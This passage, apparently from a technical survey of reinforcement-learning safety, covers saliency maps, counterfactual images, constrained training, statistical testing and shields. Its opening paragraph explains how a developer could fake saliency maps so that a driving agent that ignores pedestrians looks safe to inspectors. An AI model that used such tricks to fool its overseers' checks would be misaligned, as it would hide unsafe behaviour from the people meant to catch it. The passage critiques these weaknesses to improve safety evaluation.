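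A developer could also manipulate a saliency map to make a policy look safer than it is. For example, if a driving agent ignores pedestrians, the developer could add the same large number to all of its action scores whenever a pedestrian is in view. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the car drives exactly as before. But blurring a pedestrian now changes every score, so the blurring formula highlights the pedestrian. This trick doesn't work on SARFA, which compares probabilities. No published study seems to have tried to fake saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents, so it is unclear how well the newer methods would resist a more determined attempt.

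Explanations can also help attackers. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on cooperating agents in which the attackers used saliency to choose which inputs to disturb.

### Images in which the agent would act differently

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to a state that would make the agent choose a different action. Suppose an agent playing Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to recognise the path. If it takes the path in an otherwise identical image without the ghost, the ghost was probably the reason. Formally, given a state s and another action a′, the method searches for the state s′ closest to s in which the policy chooses a′.

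*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson et al., 2021) uses several networks to produce counterfactual images. One network encodes the state so that another can't predict the agent's action from the encoding. A generator then redraws the image from this encoding and a new set of action probabilities. Objects that are irrelevant to the agent should stay in place.

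Anyone with access to the policy can check such an image by feeding it to the agent. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) did this for five agents in *GANterfactual-RL* and found that images from the older method led to the intended action in only 17% to 28% of cases. In the other cases, the implied statement "the agent would turn right if the game looked like this" was false. Their own method groups frames by the action the agent takes in them and trains a generator to convert frames from one group to another. Its images led to the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases.

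An image that passes this check can still mislead people. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), an earlier version of the work by Olson and colleagues, warns that changes too small for people to see can also sway the agent's choice. The visible difference between the two images may then have nothing to do with the decision. The check also leaves out motion. The Pac-Man agents receive the last four frames to detect movement, but the generator produces only one. Huber and colleagues copied that frame four times for the check, so nothing in the input moves.

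For a decision tree, a solver can compute the distance to the nearest state where the action changes and guarantee that no such state is closer, as Bastani and colleagues did for Pong. If an image generator fails to find a small change that makes a car accelerate towards a pedestrian, however, such a change may still exist.

### Searching for states in which the agent fails

Counterfactuals start from a state that somebody has picked, whereas Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal generate states from scratch in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019). They train an image generator on 10,000 frames from the agent's runs and search for images that meet a chosen target. The target may be that even the best action has a low Q-value, that one action is very good and another very bad, or that a particular action, such as braking, has a high value.

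In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Researchers searched for images that make the agent value a given action highly. Whichever action they chose, many of the images showed an almost empty oxygen meter. Only "up" makes sense in that state, so the researchers suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface. When they let it play, it died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions.

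In another experiment, a team trained an agent in a driving simulator among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The team then generated images to which the agent assigned a low value. These contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The team suspected that the agent didn't treat pedestrians as a danger. When they tested it among pedestrians who looked at their phones while crossing, the car ran them over.

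In both examples the images only suggested a hypothesis and a run then confirmed it, which is the order Atrey and colleagues ask for. But in the driving example the evidence was something missing from the images, and a viewer has to know what should be there to notice its absence. The search also failed to show the most dangerous states. It looks for states that the network rates as bad, so it works best for dangers the agent has already learned to recognise, and this network apparently did not rate an imminent collision with a pedestrian as especially bad.

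*xSRL* (2024) uses an explanation to decide where to test. It summarises 500 runs as a graph with estimates of task performance and risk, and identifies the most safety-critical states. It then forces the agent to take harmful actions in those states during another 500 runs. Comparing the graphs from the two sets of runs shows the user where a wrong action would do damage, but not whether the agent would take that action without being forced.

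### Reward decomposition and summaries of critical moments

A Q-value combines everything the agent expects to gain or lose in a single number. Reward decomposition splits it up. The designers divide the reward into components, and the network learns a separate value Q_c(s, a) for each component c. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

For example, a Pac-Man agent may expect 6 points from pills, 1 from eating ghosts and −2 from dying if it goes left, a total of 5. If it goes right, it may expect 3, 4 and −4, a total of 3. It goes left, and a bar chart of these six numbers shows that the extra points from pills and the lower risk of dying outweigh the points lost by eating fewer ghosts.

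Unlike a saliency map, the chart shows numbers that the agent uses to choose its action, but those numbers are predictions and can be wrong. If the network underestimates the risk of dying, the bar for dying will be too short and the action will look safer than it is. The chart can also leave out a relevant component. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used a simulated motorway with bars for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-most lane. A crash also carried a penalty but had no bar of its own, so a reader couldn't see how much the risk of a crash influenced a decision.

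A policy summary shows the agent in a few selected situations. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm records many runs and ranks the states in them by importance, which in its original form is

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

The summary consists of the highest-ranked states, usually shown as short videos. The ranking formula is almost the same as the weight VIPER gives to its training data, and it picks out states where, by the network's own estimates, the choice of action matters a lot.

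That makes HIGHLIGHTS useful for learning an agent's priorities, but it has the same blind spot as the failure search. If a driving agent with a pedestrian in front of it gives "brake" a value of 5.0, "accelerate" 5.1 and its other actions similar values, HIGHLIGHTS gives the state very low importance and leaves it out of the summary, although a viewer would most need to see it. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, mentions summaries that instead show situations the agent rarely visits, and others that show situations in which it is indecisive. The second kind might include this state.

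### Can people spot the flawed agent?

Several studies have measured whether explanations help people to judge agents. In two of them, the task was close to a safety inspection. Greydanus and colleagues asked students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy, where one of the two relied on hint pixels. Olson and colleagues showed people two Space Invaders agents, one of which couldn't see its own ship, and asked which was malfunctioning. All participants answered once after watching ordinary videos and again after seeing the explanations:

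| Study | Explanation | People | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues | Saliency videos | 31 | 11 | 18 | 8 |
| Olson and colleagues | Generated counterfactuals | 30 | 17 | 27 | 2 |
| Olson and colleagues | Similar frames from real games | 30 | 19 | 14 | 9 |

The remaining participants said they couldn't tell. With saliency videos, a quarter of the students still considered the agent with the hint pixels more robust. The generated counterfactuals worked much better, and 60% of the people who saw them identified the specific fault, which none of them had done from the video alone. The third group saw real frames in which the agent had acted differently, but these were often very unlike the original, and many people found them confusing. The drop from 19 to 14 could be due to chance.

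Most of the counterfactuals that helped 27 of 30 people were probably false. When Huber and colleagues tested the method on the same two Space Invaders agents, its images made the agents choose the intended action in only 17% and 18% of cases. The images may have helped anyway because the generator never moved the ship in those for the flawed agent, which made it easy to see what that agent ignored. This worked for an agent that ignores one object, but it may not work for a fault that depends on how objects move or on a rare combination of objects.

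The Space Invaders task was also easier than a real inspection, because participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty and chose the likely fault from a list of four objects. An inspector usually has one agent and doesn't know whether it is faulty. Neither study showed people two sound agents, so it is unknown how often the explanations would lead people to reject a sound one.

Understanding an agent better doesn't necessarily help people choose the right one. Huber and colleagues asked 81 people to work out which object mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents. People without counterfactuals got 0.8 of 3 right on average, those shown counterfactual images from the older method got 1.18, and those shown images from the newer method got 1.65. Participants then chose which agent should play for them if they wanted to survive longer or score more points, and the groups didn't differ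 significantly on this task. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also need to know the game well. For example, an aggressive agent can score more by eating ghosts, though many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

Septon and colleagues tested reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS, separately and together, by asking 127 people to rank the priorities of motorway agents and 159 to rank those of Pac-Man agents. Reward bars helped in both environments, but HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man. For a motorway agent that valued speed somewhat more than changing lanes, 55% of answers were correct with both explanations, 44% with reward bars and randomly chosen scenes, and at most 26% without reward bars.

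People's confidence didn't reflect these differences. In the motorway study, average confidence was above the middle of the scale and about the same in every group, even though the groups with reward bars were clearly more accurate. In the Pac-Man study, people who saw no counterfactuals were more satisfied than those who saw images from the older method, although they understood the agents no better. An inspector's sense of understanding an agent is therefore weak evidence for a safety case. Organisations that rely on inspectors could test those inspectors on agents with known faults.

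### Why one failure counts for more than many good pictures

A claim such as "the car never hits a pedestrian" covers every run under the conditions it specifies. One collision refutes it, but a thousand runs or explanations that show no collision don't rule out an unsafe car. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of this kind describes the agent in only one state or a few. If accidents start from 1 state in 100,000, a person who examines 1,000 randomly chosen states has about a 99% chance of missing every dangerous one.

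Refuting a safety claim requires a run of the stated policy, from a permitted starting state in the stated environment, that violates the safety property. A saliency map that doesn't highlight a pedestrian isn't enough, because the car may still brake in time. Neither is a generated image in which the agent accelerates towards a person, unless the car can actually get into that situation. Rupprecht and colleagues' test among distracted pedestrians refutes the claim that their car never hits anyone, but not the narrower claim that it never hits a pedestrian who crosses carefully, which may be true but is of little use on a real road.

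A defender of explanations could reply that this standard is too strict, since people rarely have proofs and have to act on probabilities. An inspection that finds no fault should make them somewhat more confident in the agent, and how much depends on how likely the inspection was to catch a fault. Suppose one agent in ten is faulty, and an inspection catches 60% of faulty agents and never rejects a sound one. An agent that passes then has about a 4% chance of being faulty, down from 10%.

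The reply is correct in principle, but the calculation requires the detection rate for faults that matter in practice and the rate of false alarms, and nobody has either number. The studies above each measured the detection rate for a single planted fault, and none measured false alarms. Random test runs are a better basis for estimating a probability than scenes an algorithm picked for their importance.

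### From a picture to a property

Explanations can still contribute to a proof by suggesting properties to check, since a verifier checks only those that somebody has written down. The saliency of Amidar's score suggests the step-wise property that, in every frame, replacing the displayed score with another number leaves the agent's action unchanged. The agent that Atrey and colleagues studied would almost certainly fail this check, and the counterexample would be a pair of frames that differ only in the score. The developers could then remove the score from the input, which would make the property true by construction.

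The generated driving scenes suggest another property, that the agent brakes whenever a person is in its path within a certain distance. This is hard to define precisely for raw camera images, because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. A precise definition is possible for the agent in that experiment, because every pixel in its input images already had a label such as "car" or "person". As with policies that use lists of objects, the proof would not cover the step that produces the labels.

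Explanations can also guide a search that is too large to complete. A tester can start simulated runs from the states that a summary or a failure search picked out, and add random states to cover dangers that the network's own estimates miss. When a verifier finds a counterexample, a counterfactual image next to it may help an engineer see which object changed the outcome. Unreliable maps and images don't make the result unsound in any of these uses. A bad suggestion wastes computing time, but a verifier's proof of a property doesn't depend on whether the map that suggested the property was faithful.

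## Training under safety constraints and testing by sampling

A developer can build a safety requirement into training, so that the agent learns to keep some measure of harm below a limit. Unlike explaining a finished network, this changes the agent's behaviour. The trained agent is usually still an opaque network, so the developer has to test whether it keeps harm below the limit.

### Keeping cost apart from reward

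Most of this work uses the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function, which assigns a number to each unsafe event, and a limit d. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the task as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

J(π) is the expected discounted total reward of the policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected discounted total cost. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

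The delivery robot from the first section earned 8 points per trip on the careful route and 12 on the fast one, where it crashed on 2 trips in 100. Suppose each crash now has a cost of 1 instead of losing points, and the limit d on expected cost is 0.01 per trip. Always taking the fast route has an expected cost of 0.02, which exceeds the limit. The best permitted policy takes the fast route on half of all trips and averages 10 points per trip. It crashes on one trip in 100, the most the limit allows, because taking the fast route less often would earn fewer points.

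The older alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe event. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a designer can't work out in advance which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. Results can also be sensitive to the choice of penalty. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, it left the zone very often with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

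### A price that rises with each violation

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It replaces the constrained problem with a single objective,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d),

in which the multiplier λ is never negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its reward and cost.
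2. Improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost.
3. Add α · (J_C − d) to λ, where α is a step size, and set λ to 0 if the result is negative.

For the delivery robot, the fast route is worth 12 − 0.02λ and the careful route 8, so the fast route is better until λ reaches 200. With λ starting at 0 and α at 1,000, λ rises by 10 per update while the robot drives fast, so the robot exceeds the limit for about 20 updates. Once λ passes 200, the robot switches to the careful route, the cost drops to zero, and λ falls until the fast route is better again. The robot then keeps switching between the two routes. Its average cost over many updates is close to the limit, but if training stops while it is taking the fast route, the finished policy crashes twice as often as the limit allows.

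Real policies change more gradually than this, but they show similar swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the swings to λ being a running sum of past violations, which makes it react late and then overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) damps them by adding terms for the current violation and for how fast it is changing, which turns the update into a PID controller like the ones in the racing programs. *CSPO* (2026) points out that this also adds more constants to tune.

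Starting with a high λ isn't a general solution. Achiam and colleagues tried λ = 1,000 on simple tasks, which kept the cost within the limit but could reduce the reward substantially. λ can also fall too far before the agent learns something new. Their four-legged robot roughly met its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. The cost then rose too quickly for λ to adjust.

### Constrained policy optimisation in theory and in practice

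Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit, and not just the final one. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet two conditions. The estimated cost must be at most d, and the new policy must stay close to the old one, within what is called a trust region. For an exact solution of this problem, they prove that

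J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ limits how far the action probabilities may change on average in one update, and γ is the discount factor. The term ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy then resumes.

With the paper's settings, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 5,600 · ε. In one task, an agent collects apples while avoiding eight bombs, each with a cost of 1, and the limit d is 0.1. If ε is 0.01, the theorem allows an expected cost of up to 56, although the maximum possible cost is 8. The bound rules something out only if ε is below about 0.0014. CPO does far better in practice than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

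The paper also contains a stricter update that keeps every policy within the limit if the first policy is within it. Achiam and colleagues didn't use this update, because its steps would be too small to be practical.

The program used in the experiments only approximates the update in the theorem. It replaces the objective and the cost with linear estimates computed from sampled runs. When errors in these estimates push the policy over the cost limit and no step of the allowed size would bring it back, the program takes a recovery step that reduces cost without regard to reward. In most tasks it also adds a safety margin to the cost, using a second network that predicts whether the agent will soon enter an unsafe state. The theorem covers none of these approximations, so the evidence for the program is experimental. The original tests gave good results, and on the simplest tasks the cost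 settled almost exactly at the limit.

### What the benchmarks found

The result didn't carry over to harder tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas and objects. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe path. Each of the 1,000 steps in an episode adds 1 to the cost if the robot does something unsafe. Ray and colleagues set d to 25 and compared several algorithms in 18 environments, with three training runs in each. The table gives their results relative to PPO, a standard training algorithm that ignores the cost. TRPO is similar, and the "Lagrangian" versions add the multiplier.

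| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the simpler Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. Ray and colleagues, one of whom had also led the work on CPO, attribute its weaker result to approximation errors. They had also left out the network that predicts unsafe states, and this omission probably accounts for part of the difference. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) nevertheless describes CPO as ensuring that each policy update is safe, which is roughly what the theory aims for but not what the program did in these environments.

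The Lagrangian methods kept cost low but lost most of the reward. On a simulated robot dog, PPO-Lagrangian had almost no excess cost and a reward of 0.00. A robot that gets almost nothing done can easily meet a safety limit, so cost means little without the reward.

Newer benchmarks haven't identified a clearly best method. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which uses industrial planning problems, found that no algorithm was best at both earning reward and keeping to the constraints. In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues trained seven methods for 500 million steps on each task and found that none dominated. Learning safe policies from camera images remains largely unsolved. Some recent methods do keep their averages within the limit, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for all six of its settings.

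An agent can meet the limit at the end of training and still have been unsafe during it, so Ray and colleagues recommend also measuring the average cost over all of training. By this measure, CPO again did worse than the Lagrangian methods. Its cost was about 65% of PPO's, while theirs was about 25%. Zhang and colleagues describe frequent violations with both the plain and the PID Lagrangian method, and report that their own method lowers the violation rate by up to 74%. Violations during training may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. Agents that learn only from recent experience can't avoid them entirely, because, as Ray and colleagues note, they have to keep having accidents to learn about them.

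### What a cost limit allows

If a crash has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, the constraint allows a crash in one episode out of ten. The bomb task uses these same numbers. Agents tend to use up the allowance, as the delivery robot did. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that PPO-Lagrangian always settled at the permitted number of violations in two Safety Gym environments.

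Discounting can make the limit looser still. With γ = 0.995, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.08. A policy that crashes in every episode therefore meets a limit of 0.1, as long as it never crashes before about step 460. Ray and colleagues avoid this by summing costs without a discount. Readers of a claim about expected cost should check whether the costs are discounted.

An average also doesn't show how the cost is spread over episodes. Suppose policy A takes 5 unsafe steps in every episode, while policy B takes none in 19 episodes out of 20 and 100 in the other one:

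| Type of constraint | Example | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | At most 5 unsafe steps per episode on average | Met | Met |
| Chance constraint | At most 1% of episodes have 50 or more unsafe steps | Met | Violated |
| Limit in every state | No unsafe step in any state the agent visits | Violated | Violated |

Trained agents can look a lot like policy B. *Saute RL* (2022) lists the costs of several methods while a simulated car learned to reach goals:

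| Method | Average cost | Exceeded in 10% of episodes | Exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID version has a lower average cost than TRPO-Lagrangian but does worse in its worst 1% of episodes. Sauté, the paper's own method, tells the agent how much of its cost allowance is left in the episode, and it did much better. But at most 1% of its episodes had any cost, so those episodes must have had an average cost of at least 22. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) ran trained PPO-Lagrangian policies for 1,200 episodes. They exceeded the limit in 20.8% of episodes and exceeded four times the limit in 13.2%.

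Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a positive limit suits costs such as wear or battery use, but not collisions with people, where no amount is acceptable. They require the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to be zero. Standard methods do badly under this requirement. CPO, for example, may learn to avoid a whole region when only one action in it is dangerous. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to learn to avoid only the dangerous action. Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal version approaches zero cost when the environment has finitely many states and a zero-cost policy exists. For the implemented version, they prove only that sufficiently small updates reduce the cost.

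A limit on the cost in every state comes closest to the safety properties in the earlier sections. Some methods, such as the one in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learn a separate multiplier for each state. But a limit on only the immediate cost has the same weakness as a step-wise check, because a car that can no longer avoid an obstacle has no cost yet. The cost has to include what will happen later, or start well before the collision.

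### What a stated cost explains

People can read a cost function even if they can't interpret the policy. It contains the designer's rules, for example that touching a fragile object adds a cost of 1, and an outsider can criticise those rules without knowing anything about neural networks. In some Safety Gym environments, there is a vase in the robot's way, but hitting it adds no cost. A robot can smash the vase in every episode and still count as safe, and anyone who reads the list of costs can see this.

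Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only shift the risk of error from the reward function to the cost function, which a designer can get wrong as easily. They reply that separate prohibitions should be easier to learn and reuse, because a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. The reply is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture, and their experiments don't test it.

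The multiplier gives a little more information, because it shows how heavily a crash is penalized. In the delivery example it stays around 200, so under a limit of one crash per 100 trips, a crash counts as much as losing 200 points. A manager may find that penalty far too low and tighten the limit. But neither the cost function nor the multiplier shows what the robot will do at a particular corner, because they describe what the designer asked for, and the network may have learned something else.

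### What clean test runs support

The simplest way to find out is to run the policy many times and count the failures. If a policy fails in a share p of all runs, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than about 3/n, the chance of n clean runs would be less than 5%. So 300 clean runs support a failure rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, the 3,000 clean runs behind the robot claim in the first section support a rate of at most one violation in 1,000. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and about 6.3/n with two.

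The calculation doesn't depend on what is inside the policy, so it works equally well for a tree, a program or a network. But it needs many samples when failures are rare, and supporting a rate of one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. A bound of 1% per trip is also weak for a robot that makes 50 trips a day, since it allows a crash every other day on average.

The policy has to stay fixed during testing, because retraining the agent after a failure produces a new policy and the count of episodes restarts from zero. This matters for published figures. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each method ten times and tests each of the ten resulting policies on 1,000 episodes. If all 10,000 episodes passed without a failure, they would support an average failure rate of at most 0.03% across the ten policies. But an operator deploys only one policy,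 and its 1,000 episodes would support a rate of at most 0.3%.

The test runs must also not be used to choose the policy. Suppose a developer has 20 policies that each fail in 1% of runs, and tests each one 300 times. Each policy has about a 5% chance of completing its test without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 63%. Reporting only a policy that passed would be misleading. The protocol just described avoids this by using separate episodes to select each policy before the main test.

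Finally, the runs must be independent draws from the situations that the policy will meet in use. If the simulator and the policy involve no chance, 300 runs from the same starting state amount to one run. A later section covers whether a test matches later use. Even with a perfect match, sampling can miss rare failures. Bak and Tran's 150 million random encounters did not include the high-speed near collision that their systematic search found, and even that many clean runs only put the probability of such an event below 1 in 50 million per encounter.

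Claims about average cost also need a margin for sampling error. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its measured cost, averaged over 128 episodes, is below 25. If a policy averages 24 with a standard deviation of 50 across episodes, the 95% upper bound on its true average is about 31, so the data don't show that the true average is below 25.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes calling a policy safe in this sense as a statement about what the data justify believing, not about the policy itself. The 95% is therefore not the probability that the policy is safe.

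### Training that ends with a safety test

Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, combine the constraint and the test. The user defines a function g of the policy that is above 0 when its behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses a small probability δ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the method to language models, describes the usual structure. That paper's algorithm has three stages:

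1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound that the candidate's true g exceeds with probability at most δ. If the bound is at most 0, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

A Lagrangian method always returns a policy, even one that misses the limit, whereas a Seldonian algorithm's guarantee comes from its option to return no policy. For the delivery robot, g could be the crash rate minus 2%. With δ = 5% and each trip recorded only as "crash" or "no crash", about 150 test trips without a crash would be enough to pass the safety test. For costs that can take any value between 0 and 1, a common general-purpose bound is the measured average plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of trips. Even with an average of zero, it would take about 3,750 trips to bring this bound down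 to 2%. With less data, an algorithm using this bound would reject a policy that may be perfectly safe.

The approach grew out of work on digital marketing. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) recounts that algorithms there had to guarantee a minimum performance using existing data. Such data usually come from an older policy. The standard correction gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old one. If the new policy chooses each recorded action with probability 0.9 and the old one with probability 0.5, a run of ten steps gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. A few runs can then dominate the estimate, which makes the bound very loose. Some versions get tighter bounds by making assumptions, such as that averages follow a normal distribution. The 2017 paper calls these "quasi-Seldonian" because their guarantee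 depends on how accurate the assumption is.

Applications in reinforcement learning are still mostly demonstrations. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists a simulated diabetes treatment that avoids dangerously low blood sugar and extensions to environments that change over time.

The guarantee limits how often an attempt returns an unacceptable policy, but more than 5% of the returned policies may be unacceptable. If every candidate is unsafe, for example, the algorithm may still return a policy in up to 5% of attempts, and all of those policies will be unsafe. Repeating the procedure until it returns a policy breaks the 5% limit, as does testing 20 policies and reporting the best, because each try gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass. If g is an average, such as expected harmfulness in the language model paper, the test has the same weakness as expected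 cost. We can be highly confident that the average is low even when the policy occasionally causes severe harm.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which presents a different statistical method, points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solutions but can't regulate a policy that someone else trained. An operator who buys such a policy can still carry out just the algorithm's last stage, running the fixed policy on fresh cases and rejecting it if the bound is too high. An outside inspector can do the same without access to the training data or the network's weights.

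## Shields that block unsafe actions, and how they are explained

A shield checks each action while the policy runs and blocks unsafe ones before the agent carries them out, whereas the tests in the previous section accept or reject a finished policy. The policy can remain an opaque network, as with REVEL's verified backup, which is one kind of shield. Most shields in this section are large tables that list the permitted actions for each state, calculated over all states of a finite model.

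### A game against the environment

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety property written in temporal logic and a coarse model of the environment. The model lists everything that could happen next but gives no probabilities.

A program treats the environment model and the safety property as a game. In every round, the environment makes a move that the model allows, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses as soon as the property fails. To find the states from which the agent can never be forced to lose, the program starts with all states that satisfy the property. It then repeatedly removes states in which every action could lead outside the set, until there are none left to remove. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state is in the remaining set.

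Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If it opens at 94 litres and nobody draws water, 6 litres can flow in before it may close again, which fills the tank. The shield therefore keeps the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres, since 3 litres could flow out before the valve may open again. Within these limits, the agent can learn which water level saves the most energy.

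A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of permitted actions to choose from. A shield placed after the agent lets permitted actions through and replaces the others, and it also works for a policy trained without a shield.

If the agent trains with a shield that replaces its unsafe actions, the designers can either punish the agent for proposing such an action or credit the action with the reward that its replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may learn to propose unsafe actions regularly, since they never do any harm. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield has to stay in place after training with either option. The safety claim applies only to the network and the shield together.

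These shields have two proven properties, correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that in any environment that fits the model, the shielded agent never violates the safety property and always has at least one permitted action. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation could follow whatever the agent does afterwards. The guarantee ends if the real environment makes a move that the model rules out, because the construction counts the game as won at that point.

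An outsider who has the model can check the finished table without repeating the computation. They check that the table includes the starting states, that every state in it satisfies the property and has at least one permitted action, and that no permitted action leads to a state outside the table. The states in a table that passes these checks form an inductive invariant, as in the proof about the car and the obstacle.

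### Computing the risk of each action

In many environments, every action carries some risk, so a shield that tolerates none would have nothing left to permit. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a Markov decision process as the model and compute how risky each action is. Let risk(s, h) be the probability of a violation within h steps from state s if the agent behaves as safely as possible. A program can compute it step by step:

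- risk(s, h) = 1 if s already violates the property.
- risk(s, 0) = 0 for every other state.
- risk(s, h) = minₐ risk(s, a, h) for these other states when h is above 0.
- risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1), where the sum runs over all next states s′ and P is the transition function.

Suppose a robot stands near a stairwell. If it drives forward, it slips to the edge with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches a safe corridor. At the edge, even the best action ends in a fall with probability 0.2. The risk of a fall is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02 if the robot drives forward and 0 if it waits. A shield with a fixed threshold of 1% blocks the forward move, and one with a threshold of 5% permits it.

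Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold instead. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits up to twice the smallest possible risk, so at the edge it would accept an action with a 40% risk of falling. Near the stairwell it would block the forward move, because the safest action there has zero risk. This rule always allows at least one action, but a reader can't tell from δ alone how much risk the shield permits.

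### Barrier functions for continuous systems

A table needs a finite number of states, whereas the distance between two cars can take any value. For such systems, control engineers use a barrier function B, which is at least 0 in the states that the system may enter and below 0 in the unsafe ones. The usual condition permits an action only if

dB/dt ≥ −k · B

for some constant k above 0. B may fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as B approaches 0, so B never becomes negative. The function E that Zhu and colleagues computed for their programs is a close relative with the opposite sign.

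For example, suppose a car can set its speed v directly and must stay at least 1 m from an obstacle at distance d. Then B = d − 1 falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ k(d − 1). With k = 1 per second, the car may drive at up to 4 m/s when the obstacle is 5 m away and up to 1 m/s when it is 2 m away. If the network outputs a higher speed, a filter reduces it to the permitted value.

A real car can't change its speed instantly. At 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s each second, it needs 40 m to stop, so B has to include the braking distance. Solving the water tank game shows how far ahead the agent must act, but a barrier function accounts for this only if its designer builds it in. The condition also assumes that the car adjusts its speed continuously. With k = 10, the car in the example may drive at 10 m/s when the obstacle is 2 m away. If it holds that speed for 0.2 seconds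 until its next decision, it hits the obstacle.

A neural network can also learn a barrier function from data, but Marzari and colleagues point out that the learned function still has to be verified.

### Explaining a shield with three kinds of tree

A shield's table can be as hard to read as the original ACAS Xu table. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain such tables with decision trees. Their shield uses a fixed threshold, and they sort all states into four classes:

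| Class | Situation | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The risk of every action is within the threshold | Every action |
| Critical | Some actions are within the threshold and some are above it | The actions within the threshold |
| Dangerous | Every action is above the threshold, but no violation has happened yet | Only the safest action |
| Unsafe | The state violates the safety property | Nothing |

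With a threshold of 1%, the robot's position near the stairwell is critical and the edge is dangerous.

The first tree assigns every state to one of these classes. It is exact, like the trees that dtControl builds from safe controllers, so it shows how the shield actually classifies each state.

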